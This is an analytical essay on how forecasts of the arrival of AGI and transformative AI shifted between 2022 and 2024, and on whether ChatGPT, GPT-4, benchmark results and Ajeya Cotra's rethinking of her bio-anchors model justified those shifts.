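# How much AGI timeline forecasts shortened after ChatGPT and GPT-4, and whether the evidence justified it

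## What the forecasts asked and how to measure a change in them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds humans across most cognitive work. Researchers, forecasting groups and amateurs have for years published estimates of when it will arrive, and between 2022 and 2024 many of those estimates moved earlier, some by a decade or more. In the same period OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot through which most people first used a large language model, and then GPT-4, a much stronger model. These releases may have caused some of the revisions, but other forecasts changed before either system was public.

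Suppose a forecaster moves the date for AGI from 2050 to 2040. Whether that is a large change depends on how far off 2050 was at the time of the first forecast, how much time passed between the two forecasts, and how much of the recent progress the forecaster had already expected. It also depends on whether both dates refer to the same event, which in this literature they sometimes don't.

The date in a headline AGI forecast is usually a median: the year by which the forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of having arrived. It is not a prediction that AGI will arrive in that year, and two people with the same median can disagree sharply about the next five years. A group's date also depends slightly on how the individual answers are combined. Yagudin, Mann and Sempere (2023), in *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, averaged the median years of eight members of Samotsvety, a small forecasting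 group, and got 2041. A reader who fitted a curve to each member's answers and combined the curves got 2043. Differences of a year or two between group forecasts are therefore not worth interpreting.

### Rival definitions of the target

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, forecast when transformative AI (TAI) would arrive. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), a podcast interview, Cotra defined TAI as software with as much impact on the world as the industrial or agricultural revolution. To make that measurable, Cotra required economic growth to become ten times faster, so that the economy would double every two and a half years instead of every 25. Cotra's dates came from a model that estimated how much training compute, or how many arithmetic operations, it would take to train a transformative system and when somebody could afford it.

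The surveys of AI researchers asked about different milestones. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) asked some respondents about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It asked others about full automation of labor (FAOL), which is reached when, for every occupation, machines could be built to do the job better and more cheaply than people. Both questions concerned feasibility, not adoption, and excluded work such as jury service, where being human is itself an advantage.

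Respondents put the two milestones about 70 years apart, with HLMI at 2047 and FAOL at 2116, although an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks and the dates should therefore be close. Grace and colleagues found the gap surprising and could not explain it. Thinking about particular jobs, such as surgeon or truck driver, just before the FAOL question may have made people more cautious. Some may also have considered adoption even though the question excluded it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organization RAND, makes the same mistake when it describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment.

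The form of the question also affects the answers. Researchers asked to name the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance put it 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. None of these figures can be treated as the field's single date for AGI. Comparing answers to the same question in two different years is more reliable, because any distortion from the wording is probably present in both.

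The Samotsvety forecasts do not meet that condition. The earlier forecast, Samotsvety (2022), used an economic definition, under which AGI had to transform the world about as profoundly as cheap AI that could fully replace human labor. By January 2023 the group had switched to an adversarial Turing test, in which judges try in good faith to identify the machine. The AI passes if at least half of the judges rate it more human than at least a third of the human participants, who are in the top 5% for general knowledge and can consult experts. The organizers told members to follow the spirit of this definition rather than its letter, which reduces the difference between the two definitions but does not eliminate it. Any gap between the two forecasts therefore combines the effect of the new definition with any change in the forecasters' views.

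Users of Metaculus, an open forecasting website, predict when an AI system will meet a list of published criteria. Sarma and colleagues argue that these criteria must be checkable, which narrows the target and so probably makes the predicted dates earlier than those from surveys. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), superforecasters estimated when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters are people with a record of highly accurate forecasts on mostly short-range questions.

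Some of these definitions, such as HLMI, describe a capability, while others, such as Cotra's definition of TAI, describe an effect on society. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists (probably inside the company that built it), when ordinary products use it, and when it measurably affects society. On their account, a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

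### Which forecasts could respond to ChatGPT

The order of events rules out several popular explanations.

| Date | Forecast or release | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June to 3 August 2022 | AI Impacts surveys researchers | HLMI and FAOL |
| 2 August 2022 | Cotra updates the 2020 forecast | TAI |
| September 2022 | Samotsvety publishes its earlier forecast | AGI, economic definition |
| 31 October 2022 | XPT forecasting closes | AGI, with Bostrom as judge |
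| **30 November 2022** | **OpenAI releases ChatGPT** | |
| 21 January 2023 | Samotsvety forecasts again | AGI, adversarial Turing test |
| **14 March 2023** | **OpenAI releases GPT-4** | |
| 11 to 24 October 2023 | AI Impacts surveys researchers again | HLMI and FAOL |
| Throughout | Metaculus users forecast | AGI, by published criteria |

Cotra's revision is the one that matches the opening example. Stein-Perlman (2022) reported in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040* that her median had moved ten years earlier. Cotra (2022) published the revision in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* four months before ChatGPT was released, so ChatGPT did not justify it.

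The XPT closed a month before ChatGPT's release, according to the date in *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. Its superforecasters expected AGI late, but they had not seen ChatGPT when they made their forecasts. Those forecasts can serve as a baseline from before ChatGPT and GPT-4, but they cannot show whether the releases changed the superforecasters' views.

Samotsvety met 52 days after ChatGPT's release and 52 days before GPT-4's. Its January forecast can therefore reflect ChatGPT but not GPT-4, except to the extent that members anticipated it.

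AI Impacts surveyed researchers before and after both releases. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) stopped taking answers in early August 2022, and its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) began 14 months later. Much else happened in between, including the release of Google's Bard and the first two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the publication of two widely publicized open letters about the dangers of AI. The change between the surveys could be a response to ChatGPT and GPT-4, but two surveys are not enough to separate their effect from that of other events. Only Metaculus, where users can change their forecasts on any day, allows a comparison of the weeks just before and just after a release.

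### Three ways to measure a revision

The simplest measure is how many years the median moved. Another is the proportional cut in remaining time, which runs from the date of the forecast to the median year. If remaining time falls from 30 years to 20, the cut is a third.

The likelihood ratio uses probabilities instead of years. Choose a fixed date, and let $p_0$ be the old probability of AGI by that date and $p_1$ the new one. Turn each into odds, the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it does not, and divide the new odds by the old:

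$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_0/(1-p_0)}$$

By Bayes's rule, this number is how many times more probable the forecaster's new evidence must be if AGI arrives by the date than if it does not. A ratio of 1 means the evidence favored neither outcome.

Here are three invented forecasters who each revise their forecast overnight at the start of 2020, so that no time passes between the old forecast and the new one.

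| | Median year | Years moved | Remaining time | Cut | Chance by 2035 | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 2100 → 2080 | **20** | 80 → 60 | 25% | 10% → 14% | 1.5 |
| Ben | 2032 → 2026 | 6 | 12 → 6 | **50%** | 60% → 75% | 2 |
| Clara | 2050 → 2040 | 10 | 30 → 20 | 33% | 10% → 40% | **6** |

Anna changed her mind the most if the change is measured in years, Ben if it is measured as a share of the remaining time, and Clara if it is measured by the strength of evidence about 2035.

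A twenty-year change like Anna's often reflects only a small change in belief. Someone with a median of 2100 has usually spread probability thinly over a century or more, so shifting a few percentage points from late years to early ones moves the median a long way. In the researcher surveys, the FAOL median fell by 48 years between 2022 and 2023 and the HLMI median by only 13, but the remaining time shrank by almost the same proportion in both cases, roughly 35% and 37%.

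EdoArad, a commenter on the Samotsvety update, suggested that forecasters are about as likely to be wrong by a factor of two in one direction as in the other. If the estimate is 20 years, the truth might as easily be 40 as 10. If so, it is also natural to measure changes in a forecast as proportions of the time remaining. But this measure exaggerates changes when the forecast date is close. If a forecaster expects AGI in four years and still expects it on the same date two years later, the remaining time has halved, even if the forecaster has learned nothing that favors an early arrival.

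The likelihood ratio comes closest to what we need to judge the revisions, because we can compare it with the strength of the evidence. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, give another reason to prefer probabilities. They prove that any sequence of stated expected values, however much it swings, could come from a rational person, because we can't tell whether a swing is large without knowing the range of possible outcomes. Probabilities have a fixed scale because they must stay between 0 and 1. The proof is about expected values rather than medians, but a median year has no fixed scale either.

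The ratio also has drawbacks. It depends on the date chosen. If Clara's chance of AGI by 2050 goes from 50% to 70%, the ratio for 2050 is 2.3, not 6. And it requires the old and new probabilities for the same date, which not every forecaster has published.

### Time passing and evidence already expected

Unlike Anna, Ben and Clara, who revised their forecasts overnight, real forecasters revised theirs after months or years. AGI did not arrive in that time, which is also evidence and pushes forecasts later.

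If a forecaster thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive in each year, given that it has not arrived already, and their median is 30 years away, the yearly chance is about 2.3%. After two years without AGI, the median is still 30 years away because the yearly chance has not changed, so it falls two years later on the calendar. The probability of AGI by the original date has dropped from 50% to 47.6%. Keeping the original date as the median would therefore require evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.1 in favor of AGI by that date, which means that an unchanged date is a small shortening of the forecast.

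How far the median should slip after two years without AGI depends on the shape of the forecast. A constant yearly chance puts 4.5% on the first two years. Many forecasters thought AGI in the early 2020s was far less likely than that, so two years without it were little evidence to them. If a forecast puts 1% on those two years and 2% on each year around the median, the median should slip by only about three months. The remaining time then shrinks by nearly two years simply because time has passed. Cotra kept track of this, describing the 2020 median of about 2050 as 30 years away when it was posted and 28 years away at the time of the update.

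In the researcher surveys, the aggregate median for HLMI moved two years earlier, from 2061 in 2016 to 2059 in 2022. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) called the timeline "about eight years shorter" because the remaining time had fallen from 45 years to 37. Both descriptions are correct. If researchers had assumed a constant yearly chance of HLMI, six years without it would have moved their median to 2067, and the 2059 median was eight years earlier than that. If they had all been certain in 2016 that HLMI would not arrive before 2022, its absence would have left the median at 2061, and only the two-year change would count.

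The effect of passing time on a forecast is a special case of a general rule about rational belief. Today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities one might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely each is. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. *Beliefs Across Time*, lecture notes on forecasting by Denain and Steinhardt, explains the rule with the weather. Someone predicts every Monday, and again every Tuesday, whether it will rain that Friday. If the answer is always 80% on Monday and 20% on Tuesday, at least one set of answers must be badly calibrated, since both refer to the same Fridays. After a few weeks, a sensible forecaster would notice the pattern and lower the Monday number.

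People often shorten the rule to the claim that a rational forecaster cannot know in advance which way the next revision will go. That is slightly wrong, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith pointed out in an essay of May 2023. Someone who is 99% sure that a candidate won an election, and is about to open the newspaper, can be 99% sure of becoming more confident. The likely small rise balances an unlikely collapse to zero. What the forecaster cannot expect is a change on average. The 30-year forecast works the same way. Over two years there is a 4.5% chance that AGI arrives and the probability jumps to 100%, against a 95.5% chance that it sinks to 47.6%, and the weighted average is exactly the original 50%. (The rule applies to the probability for a fixed date. A median year can drift later through one uneventful year after another with nobody making a mistake.)

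Evidence a forecaster already expected should change their forecast little, so two people can see the same release and correctly update by different amounts. Suppose that in mid-2022 someone gives AGI by 2040 a 30% chance, thinks a model as good as GPT-4 is 80% likely to appear within a year, and would drop to 10% if none did. Their 30% must be the average of their probabilities with and without the model, weighted by how likely each outcome is, so they should rise to 35% if it appears, a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. Someone else who also starts at 30%, but thinks such a model only 10% likely and would drop to 25% without it, should rise to 75%, a ratio of 7.

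The first person could not have raised their probability of AGI by 2040 much further under any assumptions. Even if they would have lowered it to zero without the model, the model's appearance could have raised it only to 37.5%. More generally, Carlsmith states that nobody should ever think it more than 50% likely that their probability for something will later double. His essay is about the probability of catastrophe from AI, but the same arithmetic applies to dates.

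Carlsmith admitted to failing this test. According to the essay, Carlsmith had expected language models to improve fast, so the latest ones should not have been much of a surprise, but trying them still produced a strong feeling that AI was suddenly the "real deal". When a forecaster in that position makes a large revision after a release, either the earlier forecast left out something the forecaster already believed or the later one overshoots. The size of the revision doesn't show which, so we need to know what people expected of the next models before November 2022.

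## What ChatGPT and GPT-4 revealed that was not already expected

The two releases showed forecasters what language models could now do. GPT-4 also came with evidence on whether a developer can predict a large model's performance from small ones, which bears on whether extra training compute will keep improving performance. ChatGPT's popularity showed how much demand there was for such a system, and the money that followed showed how quickly companies might pay for more compute. People had written down precise expectations about capability in advance, and some of those had already proved wrong before ChatGPT appeared.

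### Benchmark forecasts made before ChatGPT

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best AI scores on four benchmarks each June through 2025. Two of them, MATH (high-school competition problems) and MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects), tested language models. The best score on MATH was then 6.9%. In July 2022, after the first results, Steinhardt published a personal forecast for June 2023.

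| | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind forecast for June 2022 | 12.7% | 57.1% |
| **Result, June 2022** | **50.3%** | **67.5%** |
| Hypermind median for June 2023, as of July 2022 | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Steinhardt's median for June 2023 | 73% | 82% |
| **Result, June 2023** | **69.6%** | **86.4%** |

Both results for 2022 fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. On MATH, Hypermind's forecasters had not expected a score above 50% until 2025, and Steinhardt had thought even that pace surprisingly fast. Google's Minerva model reached 50.3% on the last day that counted for the 2022 forecast.

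The forecasters' main mistake was underestimating how soon methods would improve. The researchers who built MATH had found that accuracy rose very slowly with model size, and concluded that substantial progress would need better algorithms. They were right about size, since Minerva's largest version was almost nine times as big as the second largest and scored only 7 points higher. But better methods arrived within about a year. Google trained Minerva on more mathematical text and had it write out its reasoning step by step. Sampling many solutions and taking the most common answer added almost 17 points. Forecasters had good reason to give wide intervals in 2021, because few people had yet worked on MATH and scores on a new test can rise quickly. On LAMBADA, an older language test, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of publication.

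Hypermind's forecasters had some excuse, because the average payout was about $20 per question and the website limited how widely they could spread their probability. Samotsvety, the forecasting group whose AGI dates appear above, had neither excuse. Steinhardt paid its members about $2,500 for a separate forecast of the MATH score in 2026, with no limit on the spread. The score achieved in June 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

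The faster-than-expected progress was mostly in language models. In computer vision, the best system on a video recognition benchmark scored 75.3% against a forecast of 73.0%, and the best score on a test of whether image classifiers resist deliberate manipulation was 66.6%, below the forecast of 70.4%. The same kind of model set the record on both MATH and MMLU, so the forecasts' misses on those two benchmarks are closer to one piece of evidence than two. Cotra counted those misses among the reasons for the August 2022 revision.

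By the time GPT-4 came out, some forecasters had corrected for this. GPT-4's 86.4% on MMLU was at the 66th percentile of Steinhardt's forecast, and the 69.6% that OpenAI researchers got on MATH by fine-tuning it was at the 41st. Metaculus users did slightly better than Steinhardt. Hypermind's forecasters again guessed far too low on MMLU. Their median for June 2023 was below 74.2%, roughly what one could already get in July 2022 by combining the strengths of two models, Minerva and DeepMind's Chinchilla.

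Whether GPT-4's MMLU score surprised forecasters depended on whether they had learned from the previous summer. One participant in both the Hypermind contest and the XPT later wrote that they had known the score months before the public and had skipped that question.

The original forecast for MATH was too low. In 2021, Hypermind's forecasters expected 52% accuracy by mid-2025. Barnett (2021) asked Metaculus users a similar question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset by 2025?*, and the answer turned out to be 94.8%.

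### ChatGPT: an old model with a new audience

OpenAI made ChatGPT by fine-tuning a model from its GPT-3.5 series for conversation. Developers had been able to use other models in that series for months, and another, text-davinci-003, came out a few days before ChatGPT. The model behind ChatGPT was also below the published record on the MMLU benchmark when ChatGPT was released. GPT-3.5 scored 70.0%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Chinchilla had reached 67.5% in March 2022, and a specially tuned Google model had reached 75.2% that October.

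Yet some people who followed the field closely changed their minds after using ChatGPT. Matthew Barnett, who had publicly offered to bet against short timelines, published *Updating my AI timelines* in early December 2022, with a new median of about 2047 for transformative AI. Barnett attributed part of the change to ChatGPT, but denied that GPT-3.5 had major new capabilities and instead cited a "prior state of ignorance". Barnett had tried to get dialogue out of earlier models, found the replies incoherent and superficial, and realized only with ChatGPT how much the right prompt or fine-tuning could extract from them.

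Readers of the post disagreed about whether ChatGPT was a better system. One found that text-davinci-002 gave nonsense answers about half the time to puzzles about causes, such as whether a window would still have broken if only one of two people had thrown a rock at it, while ChatGPT handled such questions well. When another commenter later tried two of the puzzles on several models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 each got one right and one wrong. Two puzzles are far too few to show that ChatGPT reasoned no better than related models, but the result fits Barnett's account. A third commenter, whose median forecast was already between 2032 and 2042, did not change it after seeing ChatGPT.

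This was a legitimate reason for Barnett to revise his forecast. Evidence can be new to a forecaster even if it was available to anyone who looked, and a forecaster who discovers that they underestimated GPT-3 should correct the mistake. But they can make that correction only once, and specialists who had used the earlier models well had little to correct.

The demand for ChatGPT was much harder to foresee from the models themselves. In August 2022 Cotra was surprised by how little companies were using language models commercially, such as in assistants that write emails or do simple shopping. Five days after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that it had passed a million users. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated from web traffic that it had about 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after launch. On 23 January Microsoft announced that it would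 invest billions of dollars in OpenAI over several years, and press reports put the sum at $10 billion.

Popularity is weak evidence of capability, because a chatbot can attract 100 million people by being free and fun to use. Popularity matters to AGI forecasts mainly because a company that expects customers can justify spending more on training runs. Cotra's model already assumed that training budgets would rise, so early signs of larger budgets partly confirmed that assumption. Barnett had underrated the chance that companies would soon spend $10 billion to $100 billion on training, and listed this as a separate reason for his new date.

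### GPT-4 and the scaling law

Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI's researchers had predicted how well it would do. The quantity they predicted most directly was its loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. They used a scaling law, a formula fitted to earlier models that relates loss to training compute:

$$L(C) = aC^{b} + c$$

Here $C$ is the training compute, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are numbers chosen to fit the data. Since loss falls as compute rises, $b$ is negative. The constant $c$ is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because no model can predict text perfectly. OpenAI trained a series of small models by the same method as GPT-4, none with more than a ten-thousandth of its compute, and measured their loss on the company's own code, which was not in the training data. Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, the researchers extended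 the fitted curve to GPT-4's compute without looking at partial results. The final loss was almost exactly on the curve.

Loss is hard to interpret, so OpenAI also predicted the share of programming problems GPT-4 would solve in the HumanEval benchmark. It left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and extrapolated from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The predictions were good for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest. The method worked only on problems that even the small models could occasionally solve, so it could not predict when a model would first do something that all earlier models had failed to do.

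How much of this was news to a forecaster depended on how much they already trusted scaling laws. Two hypothetical forecasters might agree that AGI by 2040 has a 40% chance if scaling laws remain reliable for much larger models, and a 10% chance if they don't. One is 95% sure that the laws are reliable, and the other is 30% sure. In this example, if the laws were unreliable, GPT-4 would still have had a 10% chance of matching the curve they predicted.

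| | Confidence in scaling laws | Chance of AGI by 2040 | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believer | 95% → 99.5% | 38.5% → 39.8% | 1.06 |
| Doubter | 30% → 81% | 19% → 34% | 2.2 |

The believer barely changes their forecast, and the doubter ends up close to where the believer started. A group's average forecast can therefore shorten a good deal after a completely successful prediction, with almost all of the change coming from the people who had doubted it. A believer who cites the curve as grounds for a large revision is counting it twice.

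Some doubters had no reason to be moved by the loss curve, because they could accept that loss would keep falling as predicted and still deny that a model with very low loss would be able to reason or plan. Loss is also only loosely linked to test scores. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) explains that predicting multiple-choice scores requires predicting the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers as well as the right one. A model may give the right answer a higher probability than its predecessor did and still get the question wrong if it also gives more probability to one of the incorrect choices. OpenAI reported that on one task, called Hindsight Neglect, models had become worse as they became larger, and GPT-4 reversed the trend.

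### What GPT-4 could do

For this second group of doubters, the relevant evidence was GPT-4's performance on tests written for people and on standard benchmarks. OpenAI reported scores for both, with GPT-3.5 for comparison:

| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam | 213 of 400 (about 10th percentile) | 298 of 400 (about 90th) |
| LSAT, for law school admission | about 40th percentile | about 88th |
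| GRE Verbal, for graduate admission | about 63rd percentile | about 99th |
| AP Calculus BC | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| MMLU | 70.0% | 86.4% |
| HumanEval, programming | 48.1% | 67.0% |
| GSM8K, grade-school mathematics | 57.1% | 92.0% |
| AP English Literature | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Leetcode, hard programming problems | 0 of 45 | 3 of 45 |
| Codeforces, competitive programming | below 5th percentile | below 5th percentile |

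The bar exam result became the best known of these, but it makes the improvement look larger than it was. Human scores bunch in the middle, so a gain of 85 points out of 400 moved the model past four fifths of the candidates. The percentile also depends on who the model is compared with. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) describes a reanalysis by Martinez that put GPT-4 at the 68th percentile of people taking the July exam and the 45th percentile of qualified attorneys. Against those attorneys, it was at the 15th percentile on the written parts.

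*GPT Takes the Bar Exam*, published in December 2022, had also given a public sign that a pass was near. It reported that a GPT-3.5 model still failed the multiple-choice part, but that its second choices were often right when its first were wrong. In five of the seven subjects, the correct answer was among the model's top two choices more often than the average human candidate chose it. Counting the top two is a generous way to score a model, but the result suggested that a moderate improvement would be enough to pass.

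The last three rows of the table show much less progress. GPT-4 did no better than GPT-3.5 on the literature exam, and it solved few of the hard programming problems. In March 2023, someone who doubted that language models could handle long chains of reasoning had reason to shorten their timeline by less than the bar exam headline suggested. The improvement on GSM8K was evidence for a larger revision, although OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on part of that benchmark's training set.

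### Was GPT-4 ahead of the trend?

In March 2023, forecasters had only a handful of benchmarks for judging GPT-4, and it scored near the maximum on several of them. Researchers have since built measures that cover many years of models, so we can now check whether GPT-4 was unusual for its date.

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5 scores 150 by definition. In a version covering December 2021 to December 2025, GPT-3.5 scores 118.6 and GPT-4 scores 125.8. The best available model improved by about 8.3 points a year until April 2024. Fitting Epoch's trend to the 17 record-setting models gives a value of about 120.5 for March 2023, when GPT-4 was released. GPT-4 therefore scored about 5 points above the trend, which put it roughly eight months ahead.

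GPT-3.5, which Epoch AI dates to March 2022, well before ChatGPT, was about 6 points above the same trend line. Over the following year, the best score rose by 7 points, slightly less than the trend. On this measure, the unusual gain came with GPT-3.5, which most people did not know existed at the time, and GPT-4 kept OpenAI's lead without extending it.

The estimate is rough because GPT-4's score has an interval from 114.6 to 132.7, which includes the trend value, and early models had been tested on few of the benchmarks. In a later version of Epoch AI's index, the March 2023 release of GPT-4 scores 126.2 and the June 2023 release 121.9, a difference almost as large as the model's lead over the trend. The time others took to catch up is better evidence that GPT-4 was early. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Epoch AI's newsletter, reports that GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year, while no later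 model has led for much more than three months. Claude 3 Opus then passed it by less than a point.

GPT-4 was almost exactly on trend by a second measure, the time horizon. Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, timed human experts on a range of tasks, mostly in software. They defined a model's time horizon as how long humans take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The best models' time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

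In METR's original data, GPT-4 has a time horizon of 5.4 minutes, with an interval from about 2.5 to 9.7. A line through the record-setting models gives about 4.5 minutes for March 2023, which would make GPT-4 less than two months early. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) uses a later version of the data and gives GPT-4 only 4 minutes. Epoch AI calculates that the time horizon grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which came out 1,020 days apart. At the 196-day doubling time that METR (2026) reports, it would be expected to grow 37-fold over that period.

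METR's measure covers mainly software and Epoch's draws on many subjects, so the two can differ. GPT-4 did best on exams that reward broad knowledge, and its programming scores were more modest, so it makes sense that it was further ahead on Epoch's index. Together, the measures suggest that GPT-4 was between zero and eight months early.

That deviation is small compared with revisions of ten years or more, but those revisions may still have been justified. The trends were steep, so for a forecaster who in 2021 had expected slower progress, even a model exactly on trend was strong evidence for a shorter forecast. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), another Epoch AI analysis, dates the speed-up in progress not to GPT-4's release but to 2024, when developers began releasing models trained to reason at length before answering.

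## Ajeya Cotra's move from 2050 to 2040

Ajeya Cotra based her 2020 forecast of transformative AI on an estimate of the necessary training compute, which she derived from comparisons with brains and evolution. The forecast hardly depended on how impressive the language models of the time were. She did most of the work between May 2019 and July 2020 and posted the draft report, which became known as "bio anchors", that September, about three months after GPT-3 came out.

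### From brains to a date

The main estimate starts from how many operations per second a human brain performs. Cotra assumed that a transformative model would do a comparable amount of computation. A scaling law then gave the number of data points, or training examples, that a model of that size would need. The last ingredient was the effective horizon length, which is roughly how long the model has to work before it gets a signal about whether it did well. A language model guessing the next word gets one after about a second. A model learning to master a difficult new skill might have to wait for hours or longer. Multiplying these quantities gives the training compute:

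$$C = F \times D \times H$$

Here $F$ is the number of operations the model performs per second of work, $D$ is the number of data points, and $H$ is the horizon in seconds. The seconds are "subjective", meaning they measure how long the work would take a person, not a computer. Lengthening the horizon from one second to one hour multiplies the compute by 3,600. Cotra did not know which horizon was right, so she calculated short, medium and long versions.

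Other anchors skipped parts of this calculation. One used the computation a single brain performs while growing up, and another used the computation all animals' brains performed over the course of evolution. Cotra weighted the anchors and combined them into one probability distribution. Some of the low estimates implied that a company could already have trained a transformative model. Since none had, she lowered the probability of those estimates. Scott Alexander's retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, reports that the dates barely change if one keeps only the human brain anchor with a horizon of hours to days, because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out.

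Cotra projected the price of compute, the efficiency of algorithms and the largest sum anyone would spend on a training run to estimate how much training a developer could afford each year. She estimated that a dollar bought $10^{17}$ operations in 2020 and that this number would double about every 2.5 years. She expected better algorithms to halve the compute needed for a given result at about the same pace. Each trend would therefore gain a factor of 16 over ten years, so a billion dollars in 2030 would go as far as 256 billion in 2020. The probability of TAI by a given year is then roughly the share of the distribution that the largest budget for that year would cover. Cotra also allowed a 20% chance that scaling up the methods of 2020 would fail without an astronomical amount of compute.

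The method assumes that somebody trains one huge model. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Cotra thought it more likely that many interacting systems would transform the economy together, as many inventions did in the Industrial Revolution. She thought the single-model assumption could make the date too late or too early, for different reasons, and treated the result as a central estimate.

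Some early criticism pointed toward a later date. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* argues that the price of compute would fall more slowly than Cotra assumed, which would make the forecast later and more uncertain. Her least accurate input turned out to be algorithmic progress, which was much faster than she assumed. She had said she spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model.

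The calculation gave about a 15% chance of TAI by 2036 and a median of about 2050. (Cotra chose 2036 to check a 2016 claim by Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky that TAI had more than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years.) Cotra has said these numbers were close to her overall view at the time, but that she would have given meaningfully different ones on a different day or if the question had been worded differently.

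### The new numbers

In August 2022 Cotra replaced them with these:

| TAI by | 2020 | August 2022 | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | not stated | 15% | |
| 2036 | 15% | 35% | **3.05** |
| 2040 | not stated | **50%** | |
| 2050 | **50%** | 60% | **1.5** |

The ratio for 2036 comes from dividing the new odds by the old:

$$\frac{0.35/0.65}{0.15/0.85} = \frac{0.538}{0.176} = 3.05$$

Cotra's old odds for 2050 were even, so the ratio of her new odds to her old odds equals the new odds, 0.60/0.40 = 1.5. The time remaining until her median date fell by 12 years, from 30 to 18, or 40%. Two of those 12 years had passed between the forecasts, and her change of mind accounts for the other ten.

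Cotra moved probability mainly toward the near future. She raised the chance of TAI by 2036 by 20 percentage points, taking half from the years between 2036 and 2050 and half from after 2050. A reader of Stein-Perlman's notice pointed out that the new median obscures this, because a headline of "2040" might suggest that Cotra thought everyone was safe until then, when she gave a 15% chance of TAI by 2030.

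A ratio of 3 would be strong evidence if it all came from new facts about AI. But Cotra, who calculated the ratio herself, said it covered both what she had observed since 2020 and "logical updates from thinking more". We have to separate the two to judge whether the new facts alone were such strong evidence.

### Mostly rethinking

Cotra listed seven reasons for the shorter forecast, roughly in order of importance.

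| Reason | Kind of change |
|---|---|
| Automating AI research would be enough | Rethinking, partly of the target |
| A transformative model may not need to learn new skills efficiently | Rethinking |
| A scaled-up language model, "GPT-N", deserves its own anchor | Rethinking |
| Investment and AI tools would speed up research | Rethinking |
| Deep learning did not hit a wall | Observation |
| Some benchmark scores rose faster than forecasters expected | Observation |
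| A dollar bought nearly ten times more compute in 2020 than she had assumed | Correction of an input |

The four most important reasons for Cotra's revision all came from rethinking. She attributed most of the change to thinking and talking with people rather than to events in the world.

When Cotra wrote the report, she imagined that a transformative model would have to do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most of the work of machine learning researchers and engineers would be enough. For example, if people would need ten more years to build an AI scientist, it would take only one year if AI systems that make AI research ten times faster appeared tomorrow. Automating one field should also be easier than automating all of them, so a smaller model might be able to do it.

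This partly changed the question, because the definition of TAI stayed the same but Cotra was now trying to date the arrival of a less capable system. In her example the difference is only a year, but it is much larger for anyone who doubts that automated AI research would soon lead to automated science. One commenter on her post doubted this, arguing that AI research is limited more by computing power than by people. The records on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks, which Cotra had cited as signs of fast progress, came from fairly simple techniques and a great deal of compute. If that is typical, removing the human bottleneck would speed up progress far less than tenfold.

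The next reason is that Cotra came to expect a shorter horizon length. In 2020 she had thought that a transformative model would need to learn unfamiliar skills quickly, as people do. The obvious way to train that ability is to have the model learn one complex skill after another, and each skill might take a person hours or much longer to learn. This had raised her estimate of the horizon to several hours. By 2022 she thought that the first transformative models could do without this ability, because a coding model could speed up AI research while doing work close to what it had seen in training.

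No experiment had prompted this. Some people thought EfficientZero, a system that learned video games from about two hours of play, should have, but Cotra disagreed. In her view, it spent those two hours learning things like which way the paddle moves, which a person grasps in 15 to 60 seconds. A commenter called the comparison unfair because the person has already spent years watching things move. Cotra would have been more impressed by a model that trained on several games and then learned to play a new one decently within a few hours. As far as she could see, her 2020 expectation that nobody would soon find a cheap way to train this ability had held up.

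Once short horizons seemed more plausible to Cotra, a simple scaled-up language model did too. Her old short-horizon anchor had covered horizons from about 1 to 1,000 seconds, with a mean of about 32 seconds. She now gave significant weight to a horizon of about 1 second, like GPT-3's, which needs about 1/32 as much compute as the old mean. She allowed that such a model might get training beyond predicting text, but thought this would take little compute by comparison.

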